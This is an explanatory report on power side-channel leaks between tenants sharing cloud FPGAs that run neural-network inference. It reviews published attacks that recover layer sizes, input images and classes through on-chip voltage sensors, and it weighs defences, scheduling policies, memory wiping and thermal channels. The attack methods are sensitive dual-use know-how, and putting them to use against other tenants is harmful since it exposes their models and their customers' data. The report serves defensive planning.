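# Protecting AI inference on shared cloud FPGAs from power side channels between tenants

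## Shared FPGAs and the power supply as a leak

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits its owner can change after manufacture. A configuration file, called the bitstream, sets what each piece of logic computes and how the pieces connect, so the same chip can compress video one day and run a neural network the next. Cloud providers rent out FPGAs by the hour. One customer's circuit may not fill a large FPGA, and a provider could sell the spare room through multi-tenancy, which means running the circuits of several customers, or tenants, on the same chip at the same time.

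Tenants on one chip have separate logic and memory, but they share a power supply. When one tenant's circuit draws more current, the voltage drops slightly for all of them, and another tenant can measure the drop. A power side channel leaks information about a computation in this way. The tenant considered here runs inference, which means applying a trained neural network to new data. Its power use may reveal something about the network, or about the images and records it processes. A provider that wants to share chips has to prevent this leak at a cost below what sharing earns.

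### What the chip contains

*A Visionary Look at the Security of Reconfigurable Cloud Computing* (Stojilović, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) describes a modern FPGA as columns of small logic blocks interspersed with larger ready-made units. Each logic block holds lookup tables, flip-flops and carry logic. A lookup table is a tiny memory that stores the output for every combination of its inputs, so changing its contents changes the logic function. A flip-flop keeps one bit from one clock tick to the next. Carry logic is a fast path that passes an adder's carries from digit to digit, and it can also be used to measure time, as described below. The ready-made units include block memories and digital signal processing (DSP) blocks, which multiply and add. Wires run between all of these in horizontal and vertical channels, and configurable switches connect the wires.

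Amazon launched F2, its second-generation FPGA service, in December 2024. Each chip has 2.85 million logic cells and 9,024 DSP units, according to AWS's launch post, *Now Available*. Together, the DSP units can perform up to 28 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers.

Neural networks suit FPGAs because a network layer is mostly multiplications and additions, many of which can run at once. A designer can lay out hundreds or thousands of multipliers side by side and stream data through them. The designer also chooses the width of the numbers. An ordinary processor works in fixed sizes, typically 32 or 64 bits, whereas an FPGA circuit can use 8 bits, or a single bit in a binarised network, where weights take only two values. Response times are steady because the circuit does nothing else. Stojilović and colleagues report that Microsoft has used thousands of FPGAs in its data centres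 for network traffic, Bing search and machine learning inference. The steady timing also helps an eavesdropper, because if a circuit performs the same step at the same clock tick for every input, recordings of different runs line up.

Part of the chip holds the shell, the provider's own logic, which typically contains the connection to the host computer, the memory controller, a debugging port and the circuitry for loading customers' designs. The provider loads a customer's design into the rest of the chip by partial reconfiguration, which rewrites one region while the others keep running. Stojilović and colleagues put the shell at about 20% of the resources on Amazon's FPGA machines in 2023. AWS says the current small shell for F2 leaves 88% usable. The shell also has privileges that the customer's region lacks. On Azure's FPGA machines, for instance, Microsoft gives customers access only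 to the endpoint for their own region, not to the management endpoint.

Multi-tenancy divides the FPGA's open area into several regions, each with a different tenant. Research systems have done this for years. Optimus, one that Stojilović and colleagues describe, fits up to eight accelerators on a chip. A processor core can also serve many customers, largely by switching quickly between programs. An FPGA switches slowly because the state of a half-finished computation is scattered over lookup tables, flip-flops and memories. Saving and restoring that state takes from microseconds to milliseconds, and loading the next design takes more time. Running tenants side by side avoids that delay, but it also lets an attacker be on the chip while the victim computes.

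### How a calculation reaches a neighbour

The leak starts with switching. When a wire inside the chip goes from 0 to 1, charge flows from the supply to fill the wire's small capacitance. The average power this takes is roughly

P = a · C · V² · f,

where C is the total capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and a the fraction of that capacitance which charges in an average cycle. The data affect a. A multiplier that receives a run of zeros barely changes state, while one that receives busy, varied values flips many wires at every tick. So the current depends on the numbers in the computation.

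That current arrives through the power delivery network: voltage regulators, copper planes and capacitors on the circuit board, then the pins and capacitors of the chip's package, then a grid of fine metal wires on the chip itself. All of these have some resistance R and some inductance L, and the voltage lost on the way is

ΔV = I·R + L · dI/dt.

The first term grows with the current I. The second grows with how abruptly the current changes, and it vanishes when the current is steady. Some round numbers, chosen only for illustration, show the sizes involved. Suppose a layer of a network starts up and draws 2 extra amperes within 10 nanoseconds, through 0.5 milliohms and 10 picohenries. The resistive drop is 1 millivolt and the inductive drop 2 millivolts, so for a moment the supply sags by 3 millivolts. (A real network has many such elements, plus capacitors that make the voltage ring after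 a sudden change.)

Lower voltage makes transistors slower. In a common textbook approximation, the delay of a logic gate is proportional to V / (V − V_T)ⁿ, where V_T is the voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct and n is between 1 and 2. With a supply of 0.85 volts, a threshold of 0.35 volts and n of 1.3, the 3-millivolt sag lengthens every delay by about 0.4%. A signal path that took 5 nanoseconds now takes about 20 picoseconds longer.

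The slowdown also affects other tenants, because every region of the chip shares the same power grid. A tenant elsewhere on the chip that times a signal through its own logic will see the signal arrive late. Each timing measurement gives one voltage reading, and a series of readings taken while the victim computes is called a trace.

Engineers can stiffen the supply with capacitors close to the circuits, which absorb part of each surge. But Stojilović and colleagues judge it almost impossible to eliminate the leakage, and impractical to hold the voltage exactly constant regardless of what the transistors are doing. Designers of power delivery networks also have a different aim, which is to limit the voltage sag so that circuits still meet their timing. A sag of 3 millivolts is harmless by that standard but still large enough to measure.

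### Why separating the logic is not enough

Providers already have good tools for keeping tenants logically separate. Design software can confine each tenant's logic to its own region, and the shell can map each tenant's memory requests to that tenant's own addresses. These measures control the intended data paths, so they do not block an attacker who times its own circuit without accessing another tenant's memory or wires.

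Encryption offers only partial protection. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, assume that the victim's images are encrypted in transit and in storage, and that the attack still works because the accelerator must decrypt them before computing on them. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, would in principle close this gap, but they leave it aside because of its very large computational overhead.

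Physical distance between tenants does not guarantee protection either. Some large FPGAs consist of several slices of silicon in one package, so a provider could give each tenant its own slice. But Stojilović and colleagues cite experiments in which signals crossed between slices through the supply voltage, and others in which they crossed between chips that shared a power source. Most of these were covert channels, in which a cooperating sender deliberately consumed power to signal a receiver. That produces a much stronger signal than a neural network's normal operation. The experiments show that the coupling extends across slices and chips, but not how much an attacker could learn about an unwitting victim's computation at that distance.

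### Two ways to sense the voltage

An FPGA tenant can measure the supply voltage using only ordinary logic. The two usual sensors differ mainly in how fast a voltage change they can track.

A ring oscillator is a loop of logic that keeps switching by itself, at a rate that rises and falls with the voltage. The sensor counts the oscillations over a fixed period. Because the count is a whole number, a more precise reading takes longer. A ring running at 500 megahertz gives 500 counts in a microsecond, so the smallest change it can show is one part in 500, or 0.2%. In the same microsecond, an accelerator with a 200-megahertz clock runs through 200 cycles. A 0.4% slowdown moves the count by two if it lasts the whole microsecond, but by only about a hundredth, too little to register, if it lasts a single cycle. Ring oscillators therefore resolve slow changes, such as the passage from one busy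 phase of a computation to the next, and average out what happens inside each phase.

A time-to-digital converter gives a reading within a single clock cycle. A signal enters a long chain of delay stages, often made from carry logic, and at the end of the cycle the circuit records how far the signal has travelled. If each stage takes 10 picoseconds, the 20-picosecond slowdown in the example shifts the stopping point by two stages. This speed makes the converter the more serious threat to inference, where the differences that reveal information last one or a few cycles. Researchers have used such sensors to recover black-and-white input images from a binarised network. Etim and colleagues also used them to recover rough colour versions of full-size photographs, though their victim ran only a network's first layer.

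Amazon rejects designs that contain the simplest form of ring oscillator, which can be recognized by its loop. Other forms avoid that loop, and time-to-digital converters do not need one. Both sensors are also useful to providers. Stojilović and colleagues describe arrays of ring oscillators that detect dangerous voltage drops across a chip, and newer monitors built on time-to-digital converters that detect them sooner.

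### Hiding and masking

The two kinds of defence against power side channels are hiding and masking. Hiding makes power use less informative by adding noise, evening out consumption, or shifting operations in time so that traces no longer line up. Masking changes the data the circuit computes on, so that its power use depends on random values however clearly an attacker can measure it.

The effectiveness of hiding is usually measured by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the secret-dependent part of a trace divided by the variance of everything else. Hiding has a limit, because an attacker who can record the same computation n times can average the traces, which reduces independent noise and raises the ratio n-fold. If a defence cuts the ratio to a tenth, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many recordings. How much protection that gives depends on the secret.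 A network's weights are the same in every inference, so an attacker can keep collecting traces for days, whereas a given patient's scan may pass through the accelerator only once.

Masking splits each sensitive value into random shares. To protect an input x, the circuit draws a fresh random number r and computes on x − r and r separately. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed size, so each share on its own is uniformly random. The circuit can multiply each share by a weight w separately, because w·(x − r) + w·r = w·x. Nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, cannot be applied to each share separately in this way and need extra circuitry. An attacker can also combine measurements of both shares, which together still depend on x. This is called a higher-order attack, and noise makes it harder. Both families of defense enlarge the circuit, and Stojilović and colleagues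 note that both remain vulnerable to higher-order attacks.

### What the attacker is assumed to have

The attacker is a paying customer with its own region on the victim's chip. It may load its own design there within the provider's rules, and it runs at the same time as the victim. It has no physical access to the hardware and cannot reach the victim's wires or memory. The shell works properly, and whoever controls it is honest. The attacker has access to the shared power supply, sensors inside its own region, and as much computing power elsewhere as it wants to rent for analysing the traces.

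Etim and colleagues assume an attacker who knows more. Their attacker knows the architecture of the victim's network, which they justify by noting that many customers run published designs and that earlier side-channel work has extracted the structure of unpublished ones. The attacker also benefits from knowing how the circuit maps the network onto the chip, including how many multiplications run in parallel and in what order the data arrive. A provider should probably accept the first assumption. The second is stronger, since the same network can become many different circuits, but a defence that relies on keeping the mapping secret fails if the victim uses an accelerator that the attacker can also obtain.

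An attacker can also have a more modest goal than recovering a recognisable picture. Etim and colleagues give the example of a medical service whose neighbouring tenant learns only whether each scan looks malignant or benign.

Sharing an FPGA carries other risks that this model leaves out. A tenant can draw so much power that the victim's circuit makes errors or the whole board resets. Signals leak between long wires that run next to each other. Heat, and slow transistor ageing that depends on the values the transistors held, can even reveal information about a tenant to the next one. The power side channel, by contrast, mostly requires the attacker and victim to use the FPGA at the same time, since voltage disturbances typically die out within microseconds.

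### Who shares FPGAs now

No large public cloud appears to let tenants share an FPGA at the same time yet. *SoK* (2020), a review of the security of multi-tenant FPGAs, described such sharing as a research topic that cloud architectures had not adopted. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) found that public providers still did not offer it, and gave security as the reason. Etim and colleagues write that Amazon's older F1 service and its F2 service both still allocate each FPGA to one tenant at a time, so their own attack is not yet directly possible there. Amazon has instead met the demand for something smaller with a machine that has one whole FPGA, introduced in AWS's *Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025). F2 expanded to Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada in November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available* (2025).

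Microsoft is leaving this market. Its NP-series machines, sold for machine learning inference among other uses, come with one to four whole FPGAs. Microsoft stopped selling new reservations for them on April 2, 2026, will shut them down on May 31, 2027, and points customers to graphics processors (GPUs) instead. Alibaba Cloud's undated documentation lists deep learning among the uses of its FPGA machines. For Alibaba and the remaining providers, the evidence on sharing is no newer than the 2022 survey.

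In 2023, Stojilović and colleagues wrote that the prevailing model, in which each FPGA is a separate accelerator card attached to a host, "is not here to stay", and that its successors would have to support sharing. Three years later, Amazon still allocates whole FPGAs to customers, and Microsoft is withdrawing its FPGAs. The threat of power side channels between tenants is therefore still prospective, and a provider can study it before exposing any customer to it.

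No published figure shows how much cloud inference runs on FPGAs. The nearest one comes from the market tracker Liftr Insights, whose newsletter *Sort of. But, GPUs aren't going anywhere* (2025) put FPGAs at 3.3% of Amazon's accelerated computing fleet at the end of February 2025, counting hardware for every purpose. Amazon's launch post for F2 lists genomics, video, satellite communication and networking among the intended workloads and does not mention inference. *Global Cloud AI GPU, CPU and Compute ASIC Report, Q1 2026* (2026), Counterpoint Research's overview of the cloud AI server market, lists processors, GPUs and custom AI chips as the key computing components and leaves out FPGAs. Inference on rented FPGAs is most likely a small business, which limits how much a provider can afford to spend on making the FPGAs safe to share.

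## Working out what an inference tenant would leak

Before choosing defences, a provider needs to know what a tenant could lose. An inference tenant has four main secrets: the network's architecture (how many layers it has, and their types and sizes), its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the inputs that customers send, and the class the network assigns to each input. The provider has to ask the tenant which of these matter, because a bitstream describes a circuit that multiplies and adds, and the provider can't tell from it whether the input images are X-rays or product photographs.

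### How often the attacker can record each secret

The architecture and weights stay the same for as long as the tenant keeps the model in service. If the model processes 20,000 images a day, a neighbouring tenant can collect 600,000 traces to average in a month. Each input usually passes through only once, with exceptions such as a fixed camera that sends nearly the same frame many times, or a service that runs each image through several networks.

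An input that is processed only once is less protected than it seems, because the attacker can prepare in advance. If the attacker can obtain the accelerator the victim uses, it can run a copy on its own board with inputs it chooses, record as many traces as it likes, and train a model to reconstruct an input from its trace. Side-channel researchers call this profiling. The victim's input then has to appear only once. For each secret, the provider therefore needs to know how often it recurs and whether an attacker could profile the accelerator.

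### Architecture and weights

Voltage measurements can reveal layer sizes even when the accelerator is a general-purpose one. In *Remote Power Attacks on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* (2021), Tian, Moini and colleagues attacked an open-source accelerator that works like a small processor. Software translates a network into instructions for loading data, multiplying matrices and storing results, and sends these to the chip in groups. In voltage traces of the matrix multiplications, the spacing of the peaks varied with the number of output channels (the separate maps of values that a layer produces), the number of peaks varied with the number of input channels, and the peak-to-valley difference varied with the batch size. The input values made no significant difference, so an attacker could average traces from repeated runs even if the victim processed a new image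 each time.

Tian and colleagues averaged 50 traces for each instruction group, and each trace required a separate inference. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 307 groups on this accelerator, so recording all of them takes 50 × 307 = 15,350 inferences. At an illustrative rate of 100 inferences a second, that takes under three minutes. They showed that traces look clearly different for different layers and networks, but did not report a success rate.

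In 2023 Tian, Moini and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon's F1 machines in *A Practical Remote Power Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators in Cloud FPGAs*. Since Amazon rents each chip to one customer, the researchers loaded both victim and attacker themselves to imitate two tenants. The sensor could detect the tensor accelerator and a second matrix multiplier above the noise, but not a circuit that only added vectors. It also recorded two large dips, one when data began to arrive from the host computer and one when the computation began. The attacking circuit used these dips to time its recording, so it did not need a wire from the victim, which a real attacker would not have. The traces closely resembled those recorded with a wire and were good enough to reveal matrix sizes, though again the paper gives no success rate.

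*Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports success rates for inferring a network's structure. One of its experiments, first published in 2022, used small networks built with FINN, an open-source accelerator generator. FINN can fold a network to fit it on a chip, so that one physical unit computes several neurons in turn. An attack that ignored folding got the number of neurons in a layer right only 44% of the time. Meyers first identified the folding, with 98–100% accuracy at room temperature, and could then identify the number of neurons every time in the networks tested with fourfold folding. The attacker trained on one board and attacked another. Heating the second board to 70°C lowered the accuracy of identifying the folding only to 93% at worst.

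However, the attacker only had to choose among four layer widths (16, 20, 32 or 64 neurons) and had trained on networks with the same number of layers as the target. An unpublished network can have any width, so the 100% result does not predict how well the attack would work on one.

Weights are harder to extract, particularly from highly parallel FPGA accelerators, according to Meyers's review of earlier work. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (Moini, Tian and colleagues, 2021) describes two extractions from FPGAs. One used an oscilloscope on the supply pin, and the other used an electromagnetic probe. The oscilloscope attack also needed known inputs. For each guess at a weight, the attacker calculates how much power the circuit should draw for each known input, then keeps the guess that best fits the measured power.

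A cloud neighbour has no oscilloscope and normally does not know the inputs. But a tenant that sells predictions to the public may also accept queries from the neighbour, who would then know the inputs for those queries. None of the on-chip sensor experiments described here recovered a network's weights.

### Digits, clothes and speech

Moini and colleagues recovered inputs from a binarised network that classifies 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Its first layer takes in one pixel per clock cycle and adds it to its neighbours or subtracts it from them. Background pixels have the value 0 and cause little switching, while pen-stroke pixels have values up to 255 and make many wires switch. One voltage reading per cycle, 784 in all, therefore gives a rough map of where the ink is.

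The correlation between the original and recovered pixel values (1 is a perfect match, 0 is none) was 0.79 on a ZCU104 development board and 0.72 on F1. On F1 it fell to 0.55 when the victim and the sensor were on different slices of silicon. These figures took 3,000 runs of the same image on the development board and 6,000 on F1, although a digit became recognisable after about 200. On another board, the recovered digits became clearer when the researchers also ran 50,000 ring oscillators to strain the power supply, so a tenant that draws power for no visible purpose may be improving its own measurements.

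Digits on a perfectly black background are an unusually easy target for this attack. Raising the background from 0 to 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, cut the correlation on the ZCU104 from 0.82 to 0.62. The repeated images did not have to be identical, however. The researchers made 6,000 noisy copies of a digit by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel with a probability of 40%. Recording each copy once still gave a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for identical images. An attacker might therefore be able to use successive frames from a fixed camera, if little in the scene moves.

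In an experiment first published in 2023, Meyers recovered images of digits from a victim that processed each one only once. The attacker recorded power traces of known digits on its own board and trained a neural network to reconstruct each digit from its trace. The victim, a small image network called LeNet, ran on a second board. The original classifier recognised 96.4% of the recovered digits, compared with 98.7% of the real ones. Retraining the victim with different weights lowered the figure only to 92.8%, so the attacker needed a copy of the circuit but not of the weights.

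The method did worse on photographs of clothes and on a larger board, the ZCU104. The classifier recognised 65% of the recovered clothing images, compared with 88% of the originals. Voltage readings vary less on the ZCU104, and there the classifier recognised 55% of the recovered digits, or 73% if the attacker had practised on the exact board it attacked.

In a 2026 experiment from the same thesis, the attacker reconstructs speech, so the leak is evidently not limited to images. The victim recognises single words from a set of 35, and the attacker's network reconstructs the input audio as either a waveform or a spectrogram (a chart of frequencies over time). One second of audio at 8 kilohertz has 8,000 values, about ten times the number of pixels in a digit image.

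### Full-size colour photographs

Etim and colleagues attacked colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values each, and made the measurement easier in several ways. The victim computed only one of the 64 filters in the first layer of VGG-19, an image network, and the rest of the network was absent. The researchers slowed the victim to 25 MHz and amplified the part of its power use that depends on the data. The sensor ran at 50 MHz and produced about 42 readings per output pixel. Its buffer held readings for only half a picture, so the victim had to process each picture more than once. Copying the readings off the board took 33 minutes per picture. Etim and colleagues blame their laboratory connection for this delay and expect it to shrink to under a second on cloud hardware.

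Etim and colleagues tried two attacks. The first reconstructs the image by assuming that power follows the brightness of each pixel. They call this assumption idealised and the results a best case, because power really follows the number of bits that switch. Over five photographs, the mean structural similarity between original and reconstruction was 0.420. This measure compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and 1 means identical. Even a perfect attack would have scored less than 1, because the attacker recovers 222 × 222 pixels and then enlarges them to the size of the original photograph. Shrinking and enlarging the originals, with no attack, gives a ceiling of 0.781.

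The average doesn't show how much the results varied between photographs. The reconstruction with the highest similarity, about 0.60, kept the photograph's pattern but not its brightness, and it had the largest pixel errors, over a third of the full brightness range.

The attacker recovers the real colours only if the accelerator processes red, green and blue one after another. Faster designs commonly process them together, so the attacker gets a grey picture. Etim and colleagues used software to colour the grey pictures. The results looked convincing, but the software had made up the colours, and adding them did not improve the measured similarity.

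The second attack identifies an image's class without reconstructing the image. It uses the Hamming weight of each pixel, which is the number of ones in its binary form and tracks power draw more closely than brightness does. Brightness 127 has seven ones and brightness 128 has only one, so an image made of Hamming weights looks odd to a person, but a network can learn to classify it. In software, with perfect Hamming weights for 50,000 images, the attackers' networks picked the right class out of 1,000 for 59% to 74% of the images. Measuring the weights with a sensor adds errors.

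The researchers used real traces to test nine images on seven trained networks. The best network classified four of the nine correctly. Each of the six high-contrast images was classified correctly by at least one network, but an attacker would not know which network was correct. No network classified any of the three low-contrast images correctly. Four out of nine is far above the one in 1,000 expected from guessing, but nine images chosen for their contrast are far too few to give a success rate for ordinary images.

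An attacker can also recover the class less directly, by supplying a network trained to leak it. A network's output normally has only a weak effect on its power use. Meyers trained networks whose weights strengthen that effect, without changing the hardware, and raised the accuracy of recovering the output by up to 33%. A tenant that downloads a trained network therefore has to trust whoever trained it.

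### How far the results carry over to a shared cloud

| Experiment | Victim | Board and victim clock | Secret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moini and colleagues, 2021 | Binarised network | Amazon F1, 120 MHz | Digit image | Correlation 0.72 after 6,000 runs |
| Tian and colleagues, 2021 | Tensor accelerator | ZC706, 120 MHz | Layer sizes | Distinct traces, no success rate |
| Meyers, first published 2022 | Small FINN networks | PYNQ-Z1, 100 MHz | Neurons per layer | 100%, from four options |
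| Tian and colleagues, 2023 | Tensor accelerator | Amazon F1, 125 MHz | Start of inference, matrix sizes | Both visible, no success rate |
| Meyers, first published 2023 | LeNet | PYNQ-Z1, 50 MHz | Digit image | 96.4% recognised after one run |
| Etim and colleagues, 2026 | One filter of VGG-19 | PYNQ-Z2, 25 MHz | Colour photograph and its class | Similarity 0.420; 4 of 9 classified |

None of these experiments combines a full-size image, a full-speed accelerator and a single run. An attacker targeting a cloud tenant with private images would mostly face all three together, so the main question is how hard it would be to extend these experiments to that case.

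Accelerators in the cloud typically run at 100 to 300 MHz, according to Etim and colleagues. If their victim ran at 200 MHz instead of 25, the same sensor would get about 5 readings per pixel instead of 42. If the noise were independent from one reading to the next, eight runs of the same picture would make up for the loss. If the victim processed the picture only once, the attacker would need a faster sensor or a model trained to remove noise. Sensors that run at hundreds of megahertz exist, and the digit results show how much a trained model can extract from one trace. Together they may make up part of the loss, but Etim and colleagues leave open whether they can make up all of it. High clock speeds do not stop the attack by themselves. Etim and colleagues say the victims in the earlier digit work ran at 1–5 MHz, but Moini and colleagues list 50 to 120 MHz for their boards. At those speeds,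 their attack relied on a simpler network and thousands of repetitions.

The attacks on inputs also assumed that the attacker knows when an inference starts. This is a weak objection to them, because in the 2023 experiment on F1 the voltage dips were enough to start the recording. The attacks assumed knowledge of the architecture too, but layer sizes are among the things that leak, so an attacker could learn the architecture first and go after the inputs later. An unusual, private accelerator would still make practising the attack much harder, because the attacker could not simply build a copy.

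The lack of other activity on the chip probably helped the attackers more. No experiment had tenants besides the attacker and one victim, and the colour experiment also left out the other layers of the victim's network. Etim and colleagues expect that noise from other tenants could make the victim difficult or even impossible to isolate without sophisticated filtering. Meyers's victims did run complete networks whose layers overlapped in time, and that interference did not protect a digit. A provider cannot count on noise from other tenants, because they come and go and may leave the attacker alone with the victim.

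Power supplies on cloud boards have more elaborate regulators and capacitors than those on the small boards used for most of this work, and these could damp the signal. But if the attacker and victim share a supply that powers nothing else, that separation could shield the signal from other noise. The F1 results show that a cloud board's supply does not remove the leak, but F1 is Amazon's older service, and none of these experiments ran on F2.

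A cautious provider would treat the leak of layer sizes as established and the leak of small, simple inputs as demonstrated. Recovering a detailed image from a single run at full speed is unproven but plausible enough to plan for, because published attacks went from needing thousands of runs per digit to needing one within about two years.

### A risk list for a medical image classifier

Suppose a company rents part of a shared chip to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. It runs ResNet-18 on an open-source accelerator at 200 MHz, with weights trained on hospital records that were expensive to obtain. It processes 20,000 photographs a day, each of them once. The case is invented, and so are its numbers. In order of urgency, the list might look like this:

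1. The diagnosis. The attacker needs only one bit per photograph and can rehearse with lesion photographs of its own on a copy of the accelerator. None of the experiments used medical images, so the success rate is a guess. Say that the attack is right 80% of the time for both classes and that 5% of lesions are malignant. Out of 1,000 photographs it then flags 40 of the 50 malignant ones and 190 of the 950 benign ones, so only 17% of the flagged lesions are malignant. That is weak evidence about any one patient, and the attacker must also know whose photograph went through at that moment. But the harm to a patient is serious, and the percentage rises quickly as the attack improves: at 95% accuracy, half of the flagged lesions are malignant.

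2. The photograph itself. A leak would do at least as much harm as a leaked diagnosis, but the attacker needs far more information from the same single trace. Low contrast also helps the company here. In tests with simple patterns, Etim and colleagues found that smooth changes of brightness came out as coarse bands and that fine checkerboards blurred, and a lesion photograph consists largely of soft gradations. The risk grows if the company runs each photograph through several networks or repeats failed requests, because the attacker can then average.

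3. The weights. A neighbour can collect 600,000 traces of them in a month, and a defence has to hold for as long as the company uses the model. They rank below the patients' data because no experiment with an on-chip sensor described here has extracted weights. If the company opened its service to queries from the public, they would move up, since the attacker could then choose the inputs.

4. The workload. A sensor that detects the start of each inference can also count them, which would tell a competitor how many photographs the company handles and at what hours. Few customers would pay much to hide this.

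5. The architecture. It leaks most readily of all, but ResNet-18 is public, so the provider should assume that the attacker knows it and spend nothing on hiding it. For a company whose main asset was an unpublished design, this item would move to the top.

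## Deciding which tenants run at the same time

An attacker can exploit the voltage channel only while running on the same chip as an active victim, and the provider's scheduler controls whether that happens. The strictest policy gives each tenant its own device, and the loosest lets any two tenants share a device at the same time.

| Policy | Voltage channel on the chip | What stays open | Utilisation | Waiting |
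|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated device | Closed | Traces left on a returned device | Low for small tenants | None |
| Exclusive time slots | Closed | Traces left at every handover | High if slots are long | Seconds to hours |
| Exclusive windows | Closed to sensors that need a clock | Timing of the windows, sensors without a clock | Falls as sensitive work grows | Milliseconds, for neighbours |
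| Trusted neighbours only | Open | Malicious parts in a trusted tenant's design | Falls as trust groups shrink | None, if the group has room |
| Open sharing | Open | Whatever the other defences miss | Highest | None |

### One device for each tenant

Giving each tenant a dedicated FPGA, as Amazon does today, removes every side channel that needs two tenants on one chip. Boards that share a power source can still affect each other, and an FPGA may carry traces of its last tenant when the provider rents it out again.

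This protection is expensive for a tenant with little work. The skin-lesion company in the earlier example processes 20,000 photographs a day. If its accelerator handles 100 a second, the day's work takes 200 seconds, and a dedicated chip sits idle 99.8% of the time. Buying smaller chips is only a partial solution, because they cost more at the board level and can create a communication bottleneck, according to Stojilović and colleagues. They suggest a mixed fleet, with many large FPGAs for sharing and a few small ones for customers who insist on having their own.

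### Taking turns

With exclusive time slots, tenants take turns using the whole chip. No other tenant's circuit is present during inference, so the voltage channel is closed, as on a dedicated device. The drawbacks are that switching takes time and tenants must wait their turn.

Switching between tenants on an FPGA is harder than switching between programs on a processor core. A program's momentary state sits in a small set of registers, which ordinary instructions can copy to memory, but an FPGA circuit's state is scattered over the chip, and each tenant's design arranges it differently. The provider can read the state back through the port that loads configurations, or require designs to include extra wiring that shifts the state out. Some circuits also contain parts that no external clock controls, so stopping the clock does not freeze those parts. Even a perfect pause can disrupt a circuit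 that has to respond to a network or a sensor on time.

Saving and restoring can take milliseconds, even before the next design loads. *Power Aware Scheduling of Tasks on FPGAs in Data Centers* (2023) adds up the time to capture the state, store it in external memory and reconfigure the chip, and notes that two earlier schedulers left out the capture and storage times. Measured overheads can still be small when switches are rare. *Programming abstractions for preemptive scheduling in FPGAs using partial reconfiguration* (2022) reports that allowing interruptions added an average overhead of 1.66% with one region and 4.04% with two, though that work had not yet been extended to data-centre FPGAs. *Task-based preemptive scheduling on FPGAs leveraging partial reconfiguration* (2023) reports a worst-case overhead of 10 ± 5% for two regions, and negligible overhead for larger problems.

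A scheduler avoids most of this trouble if it lets each job run to completion. *Funky* (Koshiba, Mainas and Bhatotia, 2025) describes a cloud scheduler that does this for single operations. When a more urgent task arrives, the scheduler waits for the current FPGA operation to finish. By then most accelerators of this kind have flushed their internal state, so the scheduler only has to save control registers and any data in the board's memory that the host does not already have. On Alveo U50 cards this took 0.4 milliseconds for 1 MB of data and 177 milliseconds for the largest case, 1,000 MiB each of input and output. Resuming that case took 341 milliseconds.

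Waiting for an operation to finish can take long if the operation is large. Koshiba and colleagues split one 1,000 MiB job into 32 pieces, which cut the wait by 96.9% and lengthened the job by less than 0.1%. Inference requests come in small pieces already. Once an image classifier has returned its answer, it needs nothing from that image for the next one, so the gap between two images is a natural place to switch. (A network that keeps a running context between requests, as a language model does in a conversation, has more to save.)

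Loading the next design takes far longer than saving the old one. It took about 3.5 seconds on these cards, enough time for 350 inferences at 100 a second. Koshiba and colleagues attribute the delay to the vendor's shell and say that Coyote, a research shell, can shorten it to 20 milliseconds.

### Data left in memory

The provider needs enough time between two tenants to remove what the first one left behind. Clearing the board's memory is most urgent, since it may hold the customer's images themselves. FPGA cards carry ordinary DRAM, which stores bits as electric charge and has to be refreshed constantly. On many cards, the circuit that refreshes the memory is part of the FPGA's configuration, so one might expect the memory's contents to vanish once the provider wipes the FPGA.

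Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues (2024), in *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms*, tested this on Alveo U280 cards in the Open Cloud Testbed, a public research cloud. They wrote 4 GB of data, logged out, and logged back in to the same machine as soon as the system allowed, about 17 minutes later. About 86% of the bits were still correct. A 3,344 × 5,016 pixel colour photograph had a purple tint and some distortion but was easy to recognise. When one tenant leaves a chip shared by several, the refreshing circuit keeps running, so the next tenant to receive that memory could read a perfect copy.

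The remedy is to overwrite the memory at each handover. Amazon's F1 service did this, and the scheduler by Koshiba and colleagues does too. But Zhang and colleagues found that the runtime software from AMD and Intel does not, so users must overwrite the memory themselves. Reading 4 GB took Zhang and colleagues 336 milliseconds. If writing is as fast, clearing all 32 GB on the card takes about 2.7 seconds.

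### Heat

A busy FPGA is still warm when the next tenant starts using it. Heat slows the chip's logic, so the tenant can estimate its temperature from the frequency of a ring oscillator. Tian and Szefer (2019), in *Temporal Thermal Covert Channels in Cloud FPGAs*, used this to pass messages between successive users of Microsoft's Catapult servers at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. To send a 1, the sender heated the chip by running a large array of power-hungry circuits. To send a 0, the sender left it cool. The receiver then rented the same FPGA and measured its temperature.

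Heaters that filled 4.5%, 12.1% and 24.2% of the logic took about 60, 120 and 240 seconds to bring the chip to a steady temperature. After the heaters stopped, the chip cooled in about 40, 90 and 180 seconds. With the largest heater, every bit arrived correctly if the chip had been idle for up to 120 seconds. After 160 seconds of idleness, the error rate was about as high as error-correcting codes can handle. Tian and Szefer recommend leaving the chip idle for about 10 minutes between users, much longer than the cooling times they measured.

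The idle period cools the chip only if the provider unloads the old design first. If the design keeps running after its owner logs out, the chip stays hot until the next tenant arrives. Heat spreads quickly across the silicon, so idling one region while its neighbours keep working would not cool it properly.

Later work extends the channel to SmartSSDs, storage drives with an FPGA in the same package. *Security Evaluation of Thermal Covert-channels on SmartSSDs* (2023) shows that one user can heat the storage part and a later user can use the FPGA to measure the remaining heat. *Covert-channels in FPGA-enabled SmartSSDs* (Trochatos, Etim and Szefer, 2025) presents four channels, two of which work with one user at a time, and reports accuracy close to 100%. A provider that rents out such drives has to let the whole package cool between users.

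In all of these experiments, a sender deliberately transmitted a signal. An ordinary inference tenant does not, and its heat reflects an average over minutes of work, while processing one photograph takes a hundredth of a second. The next tenant could perhaps tell whether the chip had been busy, which is the least sensitive item on the lesion company's risk list.

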